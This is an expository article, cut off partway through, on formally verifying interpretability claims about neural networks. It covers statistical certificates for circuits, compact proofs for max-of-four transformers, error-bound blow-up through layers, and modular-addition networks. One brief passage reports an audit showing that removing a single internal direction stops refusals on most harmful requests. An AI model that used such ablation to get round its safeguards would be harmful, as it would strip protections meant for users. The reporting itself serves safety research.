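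*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives error bars that stay valid when a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. The efficient version uses running odds much like those above. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, this version needed 102 samples to certify that restoring the circuit's activity recovers on average more than 90% of the model's preference for the right name. A cruder method, which does not account for how little the scores vary, needed 1,875 samples.

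Error bars of this kind apply to a circuit that someone has already chosen. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested the choice itself by rerunning circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of the data, and also varied the prompts and settings. Small changes led to very different circuits. So even when one circuit's score has a tight interval, another sample might have produced a different circuit that scores just as well. He and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying only that *some* small set is enough, but they therefore can't claim to have found *the* mechanism. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal.

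### What a certificate covers

A certificate bounds a success rate over a stated set of inputs and interventions. For the giving task, the inputs came from twelve sentence templates and 149 first names, and the interventions changed attention heads at the last token. With a certified rate above 90%, the circuit could still fail on almost a tenth of those inputs, and the certificate doesn't cover other sentences.

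The choice of interventions can matter just as much. Asiaee swapped internal values between images to test a simplified version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify agreement above 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but can't establish whether that score captures the causal structure that matters.

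The same limits apply to the one safety mechanism that He and colleagues audited. In five models, they used 120 to 200 trials to certify that removing a single direction from the internal vectors prevents refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests. This result covers a set of 572 requests, and a reply counts as a refusal if one of 23 phrases appears in its first 12 tokens.

Showing that a circuit works on every input by raising the threshold towards 100% takes an unreasonable number of trials. For a circuit that never fails, certifying a rate above 90% takes at least 28 trials, and a rate above 99.9% takes about 3,000. If there are N equally likely inputs, a single failing input is enough to make "it works on every input" false, so D* is about 1/N and certification takes about 3N random trials. For the max-of-four networks, that is 50 million trials, three times as many as running each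 list once. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, D* is zero and no number of random trials is enough.

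## How can an explanation be turned into a proof about the network?

We can reason from the weights, which are fixed and fully known, instead of sampling inputs. Gross and colleagues did this for the max-of-four networks, using the explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" to write *compact proofs*, proofs about a network's performance that take much less computation to check than running the network on every input.

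Each of their theorems states that a network's accuracy over all 64⁴ lists is at least some number b. The proof has two parts:

- C is a computation that takes the weights of any network of this design and returns a number.
- Q is a general argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

Gross and colleagues wrote C as a program, and running it on a particular network gives the b for that network. They proved Q by hand, once for all networks. Because Q is short and never changes, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in one run of C. They don't count time spent studying the network or searching for a good proof.

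The explanation guides the choice of C, but the proof doesn't depend on the explanation being correct. Q also holds for networks that work in a completely different way. If the explanation is wrong, the theorem is still true, but C returns a low number.

Two proofs require no understanding of the network. C can return zero without reading the weights, which gives a *vacuous bound*, one that is true but uninformative. Or C can run the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Jason Gross told Filan in *40*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, that running an accurate network on only half the inputs proves an accuracy of about 50%. An explanation is useful if it gives a better bound than such a partial run for the same amount of computation. *Tightness* is the proved bound divided by the true accuracy.

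Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round them. Gross and colleagues left this discrepancy to later work and expect existing methods to handle it.

### Assuming the worst about the remainder

The proofs rely on *pessimal ablation*, which sets the unexplained parts of a network to whatever values hurt performance most. The real values can't do more harm than that, so the result is a lower bound on the network's performance.

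Finding the worst values for every list would take at least as much computation as running the network on every list. Gross and colleagues therefore replace the real lists with a smaller set of artificial inputs, each at least as bad as every real list it stands for. An artificial input may combine the attention scores of one list with the direct path of another, so it needn't correspond to anything the network could receive.

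The simplest way to use such a worst case is to compare margins. Suppose that every logit of the real network lies within ε of the same logit in the idealised model. The right answer's logit is then at most ε lower than in the idealised model, and a wrong answer's logit is at most ε higher, so

real margin ≥ idealised margin − 2ε

If the idealised margin is more than 2ε, the real network must give the right answer.

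In the idealised max-of-four model, with average copying strength, the margin is about 21.7 on every list. On the near tie 40, 39, 39, 39, the real network's attention to the 39s lowers the logit of 40 by about 10.1 and raises the logit of 39 by the same amount. With ε = 10.1, the real margin is at least 21.7 − 2ε = 1.5, so the network's answer is correct.

But this leaves out the direct path, whose entries are typically about 2.5. If we know nothing else about them, we have to assume they push both logits the wrong way. Then ε is 12.6, 2ε is 25.2, and the argument fails. The network may well get this list right, but we have to count it as a mistake. On the list 40, 30, 12, 7, nearly all the attention goes to the 40, so ε is only about 2.5 and the argument holds easily.

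Gross and colleagues' proofs give tighter bounds than this because they directly bound the difference between each wrong logit and the right one, which doesn't change when a disturbance raises all the logits equally.

### The cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Each number added to the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

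The next proof is *cubic*, meaning that the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Gross told Filan that it needs only one insight from the explanation, which is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error.

The proof has to use the way attention divides among the numbers in the list. The attention head outputs a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst member, so a simpler proof could assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful number. But a network that ignores the largest number will get the answer wrong, so that proof would guarantee only that accuracy is at least 0%.

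The main step is a convexity argument that lets C skip most lists. For example, the list 38, 39, 40, 5 has largest number 40 and last number 5. Keeping those two numbers and filling the other two places with either 38s or 39s gives two "pure" lists: 38, 38, 40, 5 and 39, 39, 40, 5. For any wrong answer, the margin by which the attention head favours 40 over that answer on the original list lies between the margins on the two pure lists.

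This is true because a softmax average is a fraction. The numerator adds up each number's effect multiplied by its weight, and the denominator adds up the weights. The original list has one 38 and one 39, so its numerator is halfway between the numerators of the pure lists, and its denominator is halfway between their denominators. A fraction made in this way always lies between the other two. (Position terms shift the halfway point but not the conclusion.)

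With the average values for the 151 networks, the head favours 40 over 39 by 18.5 on the list with two 38s, by 5.7 on the list with two 39s, and by 11.2 on the mixed list. The direct path depends only on the last number, so it adds the same amount in all three cases. Therefore, if the network gets the first two lists right, it also gets the mixed list right.

The order of the numbers also matters slightly. Gross and colleagues proved that if positions are ranked by how much attention they attract, the worst order for attention always keeps equal numbers together, so C needs to check only two orders. Position also has a tiny effect on copying. To account for it, they assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful position, which is impossible but weakens the bound only slightly.

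C then goes through every combination of a largest number, a last number and a third number. Suppose the largest is 40, the last is 7, and the other two are smaller than 40. If the network passes with every third number from 0 to 39, it gets all 3 × 40² = 4,800 such lists right. If it fails only when the third number is 39, C counts the 3 × 39² = 4,563 lists without a 39 as right. The other 237 include lists like 39, 2, 40, 7, which the network may well get right.

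The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly a four-millionth of the number brute force needs. It also works for longer lists, because there are still only three different numbers to consider at a time. For networks trained on lists of five, ten and twenty numbers, it guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Brute force for twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

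Because C works case by case, we can also get a bound for a different distribution of lists by reweighting the cases. But the bound may be poor if the new distribution puts more weight on the cases where the worst-case assumptions weaken it most.

### Going below cubic

A sub-cubic proof can go through only the 4,096 pairs of numbers, not all 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three. Gross and colleagues make this possible by using another part of the explanation, which is that attention rises steadily with the size of a number.

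For a given largest and last number, the proof uses a gap g and treats all third numbers that are at least g below the largest as a single case. It assumes the most harmful attention and the worst copying that any of these numbers could produce, even if the two come from different numbers. If the right answer still wins, every list in the case counts as right. Any list with a number closer than g to the largest, but not equal to it, counts as a mistake.

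Requiring a gap of 2 rules out every list that contains a number one below its maximum, or 6.1% of all lists. A gap of 3 rules out 11.9%. A smaller gap keeps more lists, but the worst case then includes numbers that receive much more attention. The best gap can differ from case to case.

The direct path causes a similar problem. Its effect on the margin depends on the last number and the wrong answer being considered, while the copying effect depends on the largest number and that same wrong answer. Considering the two effects together would again mean checking every combination of three numbers. If we take the worst value of each effect separately, we only need to check pairs, but the two worst values may come from different wrong answers.

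Gross and colleagues reduce this loss with what they call the "mean+diff trick". Here is an invented example with three wrong answers, A, B and C. Each entry is an amount that one part of the network adds to the margin over that answer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last number 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Direct path, last number 20 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| *Direct path, mean of the two* | *2* | *6* | *10* |
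| Attention head, largest number 30 | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| Attention head, largest number 40 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The true worst total is 3, which occurs for A (1 + 2) and for B (6 − 3). Taking the lowest entry for each part separately gives 1 − 5 = −4, which would mean a wrong answer. But the 1 belongs to A and the −5 belongs to C, so no list produces this total.

We can split the direct path into its mean and the deviations from the mean. The means depend only on the wrong answer, so we can add them to the attention head's rows and still have a table of pairs. The lowest sum in that table is 6 − 3 = 3. The deviations are −1, 0 and 1, so the total is at least 3 − 1 = 2, and the network is right in every case.

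In general, for a last number x, a wrong answer y and a largest number z,

min [f(x,y) + g(y,z)] ≥ min [mean f(y) + g(y,z)] + min [f(x,y) − mean f(y)]

where f is the direct path's effect and g is the attention head's. This holds for any numbers, but it gives a good bound only if f depends little on x. If f depends strongly on x, the trick can be worse than taking separate minimums. It works for the max-of-four networks because the direct path mostly favours large answers, whatever the last number is.

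### What the proofs achieved

In total, Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants that treat the parts of the network in different ways. They ran all of them on all 151 networks. These are the averages for some of the strategies, with costs rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
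|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank attention scores, cruder error bound | 28.4% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path, cruder error bound | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. The low-rank proofs approximate a table with a low-rank one and then bound the remainder. The method used to bound the remainder greatly affects the result, because small errors can add up to a large one when we don't know how they combine.

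The 0.0003% in the last row is about 57 lists out of 16.8 million. These are probably lists with four copies of the same number, where attention can't go to the wrong number. There are 64 such lists, and copying is unreliable for about seven of them, which leaves about 57.

The low-rank proofs should take less computation in principle, but at this size they don't, partly because C still requires multiplying out the whole copying table. Gross and colleagues found no way to check this table with less computation, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the weights produce the copying.

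### Counting what the explanation leaves open

The last column of the table, *unexplained dimensionality*, is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of separate values that C must take from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them. For example, a black box that returns two numbers for each of 64 tokens counts as 128.

Brute force treats the whole network as a black box that produces 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof needs three 64-by-64 tables (attention scores, copying and the direct path) and two 64-by-4 tables for the effects of position. These contain 12,800 values, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

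Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that short proofs require understanding. Part of this correlation holds by definition, because C has to process each unexplained value. The trend also depends heavily on the contrast between brute force and the other proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, using low-rank attention scores roughly halves the unexplained dimensions but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

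Across all the strategies together, proofs that use more of the explanation give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. Each simplification discards some detail of the real network, and the bound has to allow for whatever was lost.

One test of whether faithfulness matters compared networks under the same type of proof. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention scores consist of a single component, which gives larger numbers more attention. The ratio of the first singular value to the second indicates how closely a network fits this assumption. It averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

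Networks with higher ratios got tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, tightness rose by 0.0002 for each unit of the ratio, so a network whose ratio was one standard deviation above the average would gain about 2.6 percentage points of tightness. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41). In four other settings, with longer lists or a wider range of numbers, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

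This is fairly weak evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The ratio describes only the attention scores, so it doesn't measure how faithful the rest of the explanation is. Some correlation was also likely from the start, because whatever the single piece leaves out adds to the error in these proofs.

### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get guarantees about networks and then "morphed" into a way of measuring explanations. Proofs were very hard to get, but trying to write them already showed which parts of a network needed more study.

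Proof length is attractive as a measure mainly because it is hard to game. This would matter if we were rewarding an AI system for producing good explanations. Gross's example is OpenAI's use of a language model to label another model's neurons, where it is hard to know how far to trust the labels. With a proof, we can check the bound and count the steps.

Causal scrubbing is easier to satisfy, because anyone can offer the entire network as an explanation of itself and get a perfect score. Penalising long explanations doesn't fully solve this. If a max-of-four network never made a mistake, the description "it returns the largest number" would be very short and perfectly accurate, but it would not explain how the network finds that number. To prove the description from the weights, we would have to either explain the mechanism or run the network on every list.

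Proof length therefore measures the work of checking an explanation, not the length of its description. A loop that takes one line to write may take a billion steps to run. Gross's target for a good explanation is a proof that goes over the weights once and the data once, so its length is roughly the number of weights *plus* the number of inputs, compared with roughly the number of weights *times* the number of inputs for brute force.

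The most serious objection is that most of the work in these proofs has little to do with the main idea of the explanation. Filan asked Gross how much of the proofs for max-of-four and for a later project on group multiplication dealt with error terms, and Gross answered "essentially all of it". Calculating the idealised model's margin takes very little work, and nearly all the rest goes into bounding the distance between that model and the real network. Two networks could follow the same rule equally clearly and still need proofs of very different lengths because one has messier weights.

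Gross's defence is that an explanation of what a network actually does must also rule out everything that could interfere. In the same way, explaining how a person grows would require showing that nothing in the body acts like a lethal poison. This is right if the aim is a guarantee. It is less convincing as an account of understanding, since a biologist who knows how bones grow has learned something important even without ruling out poisons. Gross accepts something like this distinction, saying that current interpretability is "horrible" when judged by compact proofs but is doing decently at finding meaningful structure.

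Filan pointed out that a short proof may also not help its readers understand the network. Gross replied that it would at least establish that a short explanation exists, though that explanation would still need to be translated into terms people can follow. So far there is little evidence that people learn much from the proofs. Gross and colleagues learned from them that the direct path hardly depends on the last number, but they say the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

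In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the amount of computation a proof requires as one of several possible measures of simplicity. Others include the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which one is right for interpretability. They see compact proofs as a promising way to evaluate explanations, though Jaburi helped write the cubic proof and so is not a neutral judge.

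Even if we accept proof length as a measure, we also need to know how tight the bound is to rank explanations. The cubic proof gives a tighter bound than the sub-cubic one but is longer, so neither is simply better. The comparison is much clearer when the amount of computation stays the same. Knowing that the direct path depends little on the last number raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation, and a better description of the network seems to be the only plausible source of that gain.

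## Why do small errors add up to useless bounds?

The crudest of these proofs lose most of their accuracy because of parts of the network that hardly affect its answers. Gross and colleagues call such a part *structureless noise*, a remainder with no known pattern, so a proof has to allow for the worst way its effects could combine. They studied this noise most closely in the attention scores.

### Noise in the attention scores

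Before the division by √32, the 64-by-64 table of attention scores is a product of four matrices:

scores = E × Q × Kᵀ × Eᵀ

E has 64 rows and 32 columns and holds the vector for each number. Q and K are 32-by-32 matrices of weights that prepare these vectors for comparison. (The superscript T means that rows and columns change places. The two copies of E differ slightly because of position.)

Multiplying out all four matrices takes 262,144 multiplications, but the matrices have only 6,144 entries in total. A proof that used each entry once would take about 43 times less work on this step.

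There is no need to avoid multiplying the matrices in such a small network. Gross told Filan that even in a large network, multiplying them isn't too bad. But when nonlinear steps separate the matrices, there is no single product to compute, and considering every way those steps could behave is about as much work as running every input. The attention scores show what happens when a proof can't rely on multiplying the matrices, in a case where we can still check the true value.

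Gross and colleagues first remove the parts with a visible pattern. They split each copy of E into its two strongest components and a leftover, and Q and K each into their strongest component and a leftover. Expanding the product gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. Thirty-five of them contain at least one simple component and take little compute to evaluate exactly. The remaining term is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries look like random draws from a bell curve.

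In the closely examined network, the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this last term is 1.85. Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. Dividing by √32 gives 0.33, about a quarter of the usual step in score from one number to the next. So the noise has little effect on attention, and the proof needs a way to establish this with little computation.

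### The max-row-difference bound

For a product of two matrices A and B, the difference between entries i and j of row r is

(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ = Σₖ Aᵣₖ × (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

Call the largest entry in a row minus the smallest the row's spread. No difference within row k of B can exceed that row's spread, so

largest row difference in AB ≤ max over r of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × spreadₖ(B)

For example, let A be the single row (1, −1) and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (2, 1). The product is (0, −1), which has a row difference of 1. The bound is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. It is too high because it leaves out the minus sign that makes the two 2s cancel in the product.

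Applying this bound once still requires multiplying the first three matrices to get A. To avoid multiplying matrices at all, Gross and colleagues apply it recursively. They take the spread of each row of the last matrix, then multiply this list of spreads by the absolute values of the third matrix, then the second, then the first. The largest of the resulting 64 numbers is the bound. This uses each entry about once but discards the signs at every stage.

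They compared it with several other ways to bound the same difference:

| Method | Bound | Matrices multiplied together |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 | All four |
| Max-row-difference, used once, with two components removed from every matrix | 5.67 | First three |
| Max-row-difference, used once | 7.94 | First three |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | All four |
| Largest singular values of the four leftovers, multiplied | 43 | None |
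| Max-row-difference, used recursively | 97 | None |
| Frobenius norms of the four leftovers, multiplied | 2,732 | None |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Computing it for each leftover gives a better bound than the recursive method, but takes more work than reading the entries once. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes little computation but gives a far worse bound. So 97 is the best that Gross and colleagues achieved while keeping computation to a minimum. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of an October talk about this work, attributes the rise from 1.8 to 97 to a lack of structure.

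After the division by √32, an error of 97 becomes 17.2, which is as much as the score normally rises when the number increases by 14. A proof that allows for this much error can't show that 40 gets more attention than 30. In the closely examined network, switching to the recursive bound lowered the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. In about 29% of lists, every number smaller than the maximum is more than 17 below it, so the proof covers roughly the lists that are this easy.

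A guarantee of 29% accuracy is useless for a network that is almost always right. Gross and colleagues call the bound trivial, which is slightly too harsh because random guessing would be right only 1.6% of the time.

The noise is also not perfectly random. Replacing the entries of the four leftovers with random values of the same typical size gave a largest row difference of 1.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so some unknown pattern makes the difference slightly larger than random noise would. An estimate that treated the noise as random would have been much closer to the real value than 97, but too low.

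### How fast the worst case grows

A gap like the one between 1.85 and 97 also arises in the product of four d-by-d matrices whose entries all have size η and independent random signs. Each entry of the product is a sum over every route through the matrices. There are d choices of index at each of the three places where two matrices meet, so there are d³ routes, and each contributes either η⁴ or −η⁴.

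If all the signs agree, the entry reaches d³η⁴. With random signs, most contributions cancel. The contributions from different routes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to d³η⁸, and the typical size is the square root of that, d^1.5 η⁴. The worst case is therefore d^1.5 times the typical case. At d = 32, there are 32,768 routes and the ratio is about 181.

The ratio in the real network is only about 52, partly because 1.85 is the largest difference in any of 64 rows.

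Each further matrix multiplies the factor by √d. The factor is about 6 million for ten matrices of width 32 and about 260,000 for four matrices of width 4,096. Larger networks have wider matrices and more of them, and both increase the factor.

### Errors that pass through layers

Networks also have nonlinear steps between their matrices, and one common way to deal with these is to limit how much each layer can magnify an error. A layer has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. Suppose that each layer also differs from the idealised model by an error of its own, of at most ε. An error of e entering a layer then leaves it as at most Le + ε, and after n layers the total is at most

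ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ten layers, the bound is 10ε if L is 1 and 1,023ε if L is 2. A transformer layer adds its update to its input, so if the update has Lipschitz constant ℓ, this method gives the layer a constant of 1 + ℓ. Since this constant is always above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how large such bounds become, even when training is designed to keep them small. A transformer with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, we can't rule out that a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place changes every output. The network is presumably far less sensitive than that, but we can't conclude so from the bound.

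*Interval propagation* is another way to follow errors through a network. It records a lower and an upper limit for each number and works out new limits after every step. Gross told Filan that earlier proofs about networks mostly combined it with splitting the inputs into cases.

Interval propagation gives loose bounds because it doesn't track how numbers vary together. Suppose that two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, and each layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees. The possible pairs form a square. The first rotation tilts the square without enlarging it, but the limits on each number widen to ±1.41. Interval propagation then treats every pair within those limits as possible, so after the second rotation the limits are ±2. After eight rotations, every pair is back where it started, but the limits are 16 times too wide.

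A rotation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a Lipschitz bound wouldn't grow in this example. The choice of method can matter a great deal, and choosing well depends on knowing something about the layers.

Gross expected the same problem in a planned proof about a language model, where a small error in describing the model's internal activity would pass through the whole network. He thought the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the description used nearly as many features as there were data points.

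### Networks that correct errors

Trained networks work reasonably well, so their errors can't grow as fast as these bounds allow. One possible reason is that the networks remove small errors as they compute.

Suppose a step removes small errors from a yes-or-no variable, where 0 means no and 1 means yes. The step outputs 0 for anything below 0.25 and 1 for anything above 0.75, with a straight line in between. If an error has moved the variable from 0 to 0.2, the step returns it to exactly 0. But the straight line has a slope of 2, so the step's Lipschitz constant is 2, and the bound on error growth over ten such steps is 2^10, or 1,024. The slope is 2 only between 0.25 and 0.75, and the variable never enters that range while errors stay below 0.25. If a proof showed that errors stay that small, the error could be counted as zero after every step.

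The task is harder when a network uses *superposition*, which means representing more features than it has dimensions. The network gives each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the rest, an effect called *interference*.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a network could compute in this way while limiting the interference. Their networks work with yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. A single layer can compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active, with a small error. If such layers simply follow one another, the error may grow exponentially.

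They therefore put a correction layer after each computing layer. In d dimensions, a correction layer can handle about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the incoming interference is small enough, on the order of 1/√d, the layer returns the same features with much less of it. The number of layers can then be any polynomial in the number of features, and the result is still correct for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives another construction that eliminates the error and works at any depth.

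These results show that suitable weights exist, but it is less clear whether training finds them. In one test, a network with 50 neurons has to compute 100 simple functions. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), researchers later argued that ordinary training on this task mostly finds a shortcut that doesn't compute in superposition. Training that penalises the fourth power of each error, which punishes large errors more heavily than the usual square, does produce a network that computes in superposition.

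Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for error correction in six language models. They altered a model's internal vector at an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network. The changes had almost no effect until they passed a threshold size, as we would expect if the models correct small errors.

They then tested whether the models treat features differently from other directions, since a network that corrects errors must preserve real features while removing interference. They found candidate features by comparing sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and pushed the vector along two of these directions at once. If x and y are the sizes of the two pushes, and a and b are the sizes that reach the threshold alone, the threshold for mixtures approximately follows

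(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

After rescaling, a mixture reaches the threshold at the same overall size as a single direction if p is 2. If p is larger, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. In the main model, the median p was 2.30 for candidate features and 2.02 for random directions. Candidate features had the higher median in all six models.

The effect is consistent but small. With p at 2.30, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used moderately wrong directions. They also acknowledge that the models might be robust to small changes for some other reason.

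Even if language models do correct errors, this doesn't yet give us a bound. The experiment used median responses over 30 short prompts, while a proof has to cover the most sensitive direction on the worst input. By one measure, the most sensitive directions had up to 70 times as much effect as the least sensitive. Unless we can prove that the remainder avoids the sensitive directions, we have to assume that it points along them.

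In many networks, there may also be no short explanation that people could understand for why errors don't compound, as Gross and colleagues speculate. They cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a wide enough layer with random weights almost always lets us read off, with only a small error, whether any given pair of features is active. Because those weights are random, they have no designed pattern that a proof could use.

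### Changing the network or sampling it

Gross described three remedies to Filan in March 2025. Projects he was advising had begun work on the first, but he gave no results for any of them.

**Fine-tuning** means training the network further to shrink the noise. A modest reduction could help a lot because the recursive bound is proportional to the size of each of the four leftovers. Halving all four would divide the bound by 16, from 97 to about 6, which is close to the proof's result from multiplying three of the matrices.

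In the max-of-four networks, this should reduce accuracy only slightly, since the noise does nothing useful. But the resulting proof would apply only to the fine-tuned network, not the original. The loss of accuracy could also be much larger in a language model. In the Lipschitz experiment, which used a different kind of intervention, a strict limit on error growth cut accuracy by almost half.

Fine-tuning can't remove noise that comes from other circuits doing useful work, so Gross suggests replacing random-looking structure with systematic structure. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular set means checking every pair. For 128 vectors of length 64, checking all 8,128 pairs takes about 520,000 multiplications.

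A systematic set of vectors can avoid this. One such set combines the 64 coordinate axes with 64 vectors whose entries are all 1/8 or −1/8, arranged in a standard pattern (a Hadamard matrix) that puts these vectors at right angles to each other. No two of the 128 vectors overlap by more than 1/8. Proving this only requires reading the 8,192 entries and confirming that they follow the pattern. This remedy, too, requires replacing the original network, and it is difficult to get a network to use such a pattern and still perform well.

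**Sampling** does not change the network. Filan suggested computing a few randomly chosen entries of the product and, if they are small, inferring that the rest probably are too. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out the details. One complication is that errors along different paths through the network may not be independent, because the paths share matrices.

Checking random entries, like running random trials of a circuit, can show that large values are rare but not that there are none. If exactly one of the product's 4,096 entries is dangerously large, a random sample of 50 will miss it almost 99% of the time.

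Rarity may be enough for a bound on average accuracy, because each entry affects only lists with a particular last number and a particular other number, which make up about 0.07% of all lists. Gross would use proofs for the parts of a network that have a known structure, and would use sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest.

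## Can the error of a nonlinear layer be bounded?

The max-of-four networks have no neurons, but most networks do. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron with a negative sum is therefore off and has no effect on the output.

If we knew which neurons were on, we could ignore the ReLU and multiply the matrices on either side of it into one. But different inputs may switch on different sets of neurons, and a layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² possible sets. Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) still bounds much of the error in one such layer without running it on every input.

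### Addition on a clock face

The networks take two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and output the remainder of a + b after division by 59. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, so we can easily check them all and compare any bound with the actual error.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already reverse-engineered a similar network that adds two numbers, a and b, and takes the remainder after dividing by 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds their angles. If the number n sits at angle kn, the logit of a possible answer c is proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. The network does this for several values of k, called frequencies, and adds the results. This *clock* algorithm explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

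In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different method in networks whose attention always gives a and b equal weight. This method, the *pizza* algorithm, takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle and doubles its angle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4. In general, the midpoint lies at an angle of k(a+b)/2 or directly opposite, and doubling either angle gives k(a+b).

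The logits are proportional to |cos(k(a−b)/2)| × cos(k(a+b−c)). The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the algorithm's weakness because it is zero for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, whose midpoint is at the centre and so has no direction.

Both accounts describe the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons double an angle. Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons and found numerically that their combined output follows a wave with the doubled angle, which amounts to running the layer and looking at the result.

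### From a sum to an integral

Yip and colleagues studied pizza networks with 512 neurons. In their main example, each neuron works mostly at one frequency k = 2πn/59, where n is 12, 18, 21 or 22. Its input is a wave, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ), where the *input phase* φ determines where the wave peaks. Its effect on the logit of c is another wave, cos(kc + ψ), whose *output phase* ψ is almost exactly 2φ. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread around the whole circle.

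Write s for k(a+b)/2, and leave out the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency. Together, these neurons add

Σ wᵢ × ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit of c, where wᵢ is the strength of neuron i. With enough neurons, and strengths that match the gaps between their phases, this sum approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

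To check this, let θ = s + φ and D = k(a+b−c). The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine term integrates to zero because its contributions at θ and −θ cancel. ReLU(cos θ) is zero except between −π/2 and π/2, so the cosine term gives cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range, or ⅔ cos D.

The input still determines which neurons are on. But changing a + b only moves the curve around the circle, and the area for the right answer stays the same. (If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the opposite neurons are on, again with the same area.)

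### The rectangles

Here is an invented layer with 12 neurons whose phases are 30° apart. For an input with s = 0, five of them are on:

| Input phase | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the neuron | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Effect on the right answer | −0.25 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
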